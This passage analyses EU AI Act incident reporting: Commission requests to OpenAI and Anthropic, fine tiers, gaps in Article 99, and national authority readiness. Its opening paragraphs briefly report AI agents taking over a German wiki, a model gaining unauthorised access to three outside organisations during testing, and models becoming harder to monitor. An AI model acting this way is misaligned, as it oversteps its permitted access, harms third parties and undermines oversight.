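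OpenAI's later conduct left the reporting threshold unclear. In September, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki its agents had taken over. Hennis doubts that this event met the legal definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. He suggests that the code makes such cautious reporting easier, because signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Yet a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew of that incident anyway and was in contact with the company.

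In August, the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time, sending leading developers general requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. By October, it had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

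According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An adequate incident report would have answered most of the questions about the incidents.

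The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require independent external investigations of incidents. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims and, where necessary, to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

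No formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic had opened by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. They also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission took that approach, it would not have to prove that either company reported too little or too late, but it would still have to show that the exemption for research does not apply.

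## Fines for failing to report, and whether national authorities are ready

The AI Act sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching a long list of duties, but Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, is not on the list. The AI Office can still fine a company for a missed report. A national authority must either rely indirectly on another article or use a penalty in its own country's law. In 2026, many countries were still writing those laws, and some had not yet named an authority.

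### How high the fines can go

Article 99, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its amended form, sets three tiers of maximum fine. Each tier specifies a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, which have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but are not yet large, but only for the second and third tiers.

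The second-tier ceiling for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. For a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, the ceiling is €600,000.

| Breach | Large company (€2 billion) | Small mid-cap (€100 million) | Small firm (€20 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited AI practices: €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €35 million | €1.4 million |
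| Listed duties of providers, deployers and others: €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities: €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1 million | €200,000 |

These amounts are maximums. When setting a fine, an authority must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the company acted intentionally, what it did to limit the harm, and whether other authorities have already fined it for the same thing. The authority must also consider how it learned of the infringement, including whether the company came forward, which gives a provider that has missed its deadline some reason to report late rather than not at all. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a public hospital could be fined in one country but not in another.

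### The gap in Article 99(4)

The second tier of fines covers providers' duties under Article 16, deployers' duties under Article 26, the transparency rules in Article 50, and various duties of importers, distributors, authorised representatives and notified bodies. The Omnibus added two duties of companies in the AI supply chain (Article 25) to this tier, but not Article 73.

An authority might still be able to fine a provider for a missed report through Article 16, which requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17. That system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider that has no such procedure, or whose staff routinely ignore it, breaches a listed duty and faces the 3% ceiling. A provider that has a sound procedure but misses one deadline is harder to fine, because Article 17 requires only the procedure. Some small firms will have a further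 defence, because the amended Article 63 lets them comply with parts of the quality-management rules in a simplified way. The Commission has yet to specify which parts.

Article 16 also refers to Article 20, which requires a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to inform the market surveillance authority immediately. This is probably the stronger basis for a fine, because it requires providers to notify the authority. But the duty covers risks rather than incidents, and a provider that fixed the fault within hours could argue that no risk remained to report.

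The position of deployers is clearer, because their duty to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident is in Article 26, which is on the list. An employer that notices its hiring tool is discriminating and tells nobody can therefore face a 3% fine, while the company that made the tool and hid the same incident might escape one. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this, because the main duty to report is the provider's.

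In many cases the authority will not need to prove a failure to report. A discriminatory tool will often breach the Act's requirements on data or accuracy, which Article 16 obliges providers to meet. The authority can fine the provider for that breach and treat the failure to report as an aggravating factor. It cannot do this if the system met every requirement and still caused harm. The third tier of fines is little help either, because it covers only information supplied "in reply to a request". That includes a misleading answer to the authority's follow-up questions but not a misleading incident report.

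That leaves Article 99(1), which as amended requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, so a country with no penalty for a missed report is not complying with the Act. The article doesn't fix an amount, but the penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. They may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. One country could fine a provider millions for a missed report while another sends it a warning, although a warning would do little to dissuade a company from concealing a death. It is also unclear whether the lower ceiling for small firms applies to these national fines, because the rule setting that ceiling refers only to the three tiers.

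### What the AI Office can do

The European Parliament and Council closed the gap for systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 75c(4) allows the second-tier fine for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The same maximum applies if a company disobeys the AI Office's decisions or breaks a binding commitment.

A provider facing a national fine could argue from this wording that the legislators knew how to go beyond the list and did so only for the AI Office. The national authority could reply that the same amendment put "any infringement" into Article 99(1), so member states have to close the gap themselves. Both arguments are sound, so a member state may punish a missed report, but it needs a national rule to do so because the 3% tier does not apply automatically.

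The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate daily until the company complies. It can use them to compel a company to submit to an investigation, answer a formal information request, take corrective action or obey a decision that it has broken the Act. The limit is 5% of average daily income or turnover. A daily basis is the only sensible reading, although the clumsy wording could literally mean 5% of annual turnover for every day. The company with a turnover of €2 billion takes in about €5.5 million a day, so it would pay up to €274,000 a day. At that rate, its payments would match the maximum second-tier fine after 219 days. The AI Office can't use these payments to punish a late report, but it can use them if a company refuses an order to hand over the facts of an incident.

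Two other sets of rules appear to cover missed reports. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €750,000 for breaching any requirement of the Act other than the prohibitions. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaching the rules on models, which include a separate duty to report incidents. National authorities, which will probably receive most reports on high-risk systems, have the weakest basis in the Act for punishing a missed report.

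### Spain, Italy and Ireland

Spain has the clearest rule of the three, but only in a draft law. The draft, which the government published in March 2025, classes an operator's failure to report a serious incident as a very serious infringement, with a fine of €7.5 million to €15 million, or 2% to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Future of Life Institute, which tracks national implementation, still listed it as a draft on 17 June 2026. Spain already has a specialised supervisor, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, which it set up in 2023.

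Italy was the first member state to pass a national law implementing the Act. Law 132/2025 has been in force since 10 October 2025 and makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority. The law leaves some matters to government decrees, including the adaptation of Italy's penalties, so a provider has to look for a decree to find the fine for failing to report.

Ireland has not passed an AI law, but Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025, which is in force, designates 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. It does not create a system of fines. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026), a survey of 19 countries, found in April that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law and that nine others had proposals. The penalty for not reporting should normally come from the country where the incident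 occurred, since that is where the report is due. For a company based in Dublin that hides an incident in Madrid, the relevant penalties would normally be those in the Spanish bill.

### Which countries have named their authorities

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted a national implementing law and 13 had not announced any authorities.

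Progress since then has been slow. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European Commission's list had eight single points of contact in March 2026. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page marks three of the eight, those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption at national level. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a country that fails to designate an authority.

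The Future of Life Institute's June count is higher because it doesn't depend on what the Commission has published. Nine member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. This group included Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, so arrangements were still incomplete in most of the EU's largest countries. Six had designated no authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies.

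Even the nine have not all finished designating authorities. The Institute counts Denmark because a law in force since August 2025 names three authorities. Yet in August 2026 the Danish digital ministry said it was still working on designating supervisors for the transparency rules that had just begun to apply, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The government put the bill off until the next parliamentary year, and the Confederation of Danish Industry complained that companies can't put off compliance in the same way. The 2025 law apparently did not settle who would supervise the parts of the Act that took effect later, and other countries with early laws may have the same problem when the high-risk rules begin to apply.

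*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) has the most recent count, dated 1 September 2026. Its database lists 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), 41 of them market surveillance authorities. The database seems to include bodies that governments have chosen but not yet appointed, so it may overstate how many can lawfully act today. For example, it includes the Austrian and Belgian communications regulators, which the Future of Life Institute described in June as only expected to take the role. It also classes the Netherlands as centralised, although the Dutch bill would divide the work among ten authorities.

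The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the slower countries until December 2027 to prepare. A bill that reaches parliament in 2027 could still pass in time, but the new authority would have little time to hire staff before the first reports arrive.

### Staff and money

The Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, but doesn't define "adequate". The Future of Life Institute's overview shows which bodies exist but not how many people they employ. Under Article 70(6), member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staff. The next reports are due by 2 August 2027, four months before incident reporting starts in practice. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must review whether the authorities' resources are adequate and what fines countries have imposed.

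The AI Office is the easiest point of comparison. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September, the New York Times put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people and reported that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). These people deal with the most capable models, not with hiring tools, so we can infer little from these figures about the Office's capacity to handle incident reports on high-risk systems. But if the Commission can spare only about 40 people for the world's leading AI developers, a small member state is unlikely to have many specialists for everything else. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but its funding still depends on each year's budget under the EU's normal procedure.

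How much staff a national authority needs depends on how many reports it gets, which is very hard to forecast. A broad reading of harm (c) could produce a very large number, while under the Commission's narrower reading a small country might get only a handful a year. The seven-day deadline makes even modest numbers demanding. An authority that received two reports a week would always have about two cases inside the seven days, on top of its longer investigations. The reports may also require different expertise, since staff who can judge a boiler control may not be able to judge a CV-ranking model.

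### What the figure of 2,000 authorities counts

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives a far higher number than the 41 in Cabas Arráiz's database because the two figures measure different things. CMS counts the authorities that member states have notified to the Commission for existing product law, reasoning that each becomes an AI authority when the products it oversees contain AI. They include a regional inspectorate in Madeira, the Greek recycling agency and an occupational safety office in northern Finland. Adding 208 fundamental rights bodies brings the total to more than 2,200.

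Existing authorities for products such as toys and lifts take on AI without waiting for a national AI law. A country with no AI authority may well have a competent lift inspectorate, for example. Pinto's survey includes these authorities only if a national law names them, so its designation counts understate how much supervision already exists.

CMS's figure of 2,000 is much too high as a count of bodies that might receive an incident report, because it covers 38 product categories, including some, such as crystal glass, tobacco and textile labelling, that are not in Annex I of the AI Act. Section A of the annex contains only eleven product laws now that the Omnibus has moved machinery out. CMS also treats the list as evidence that member states met their deadline for notifying AI authorities, but this does not fit with the other counts.

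### Sector knowledge or a single approach

The argument for using many authorities is that each knows its own field. CMS points out that regulating banking now requires regulating the AI that banks use, and the same goes for insurance and physical products. This expertise is most useful after an incident, when the authority has only a week to decide whether the risk is serious. A gas appliance inspector, for example, already knows how boilers fail and which manufacturers respond quickly.

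For many Annex III uses, such as hiring and education, few countries already have a regulator that checks the tools. Cullen International found that nine of the countries it surveyed, including Germany and the Netherlands, had given or planned to give enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. A telecoms regulator has technical staff and experience with large companies, but no special knowledge of discrimination in recruitment, so it will depend on equality bodies for that. The case for 27 separate national supervisors is weaker for these systems.

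Critics worry that the same incident will have different consequences in different countries. Marcelin cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement, and CMS considers some inconsistency unavoidable in the first years. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do. But for incident reports the rules also differ, because each country sets its own penalty for not reporting. A provider that sells the same hiring tool in ten countries could face ten different penalties for the same failure to report, although each authority should take the others' fines into account.

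Marcelin contrasts the Act with the EU's data protection law, which requires national authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop". The AI Act relies mainly on the European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board advises, collects good practice and helps authorities harmonise how they work. One of its two permanent subgroups brings together the market surveillance authorities and is the natural place for them to agree on what counts as a serious risk or a reportable rights infringement. Uuk reports that at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, member states exchanged experience of market surveillance and approved rules that give the Board an elected chair with a two-year term.

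The Board cannot overrule a national authority, although the Commission can under Article 81 once an authority has taken a measure against a system and someone has objected. If an authority wrongly decides not to act on a report, there is no measure to object to. The other countries' best protection is then the authority's notification to the Commission, because they can act in their own markets if the Commission passes the information on.
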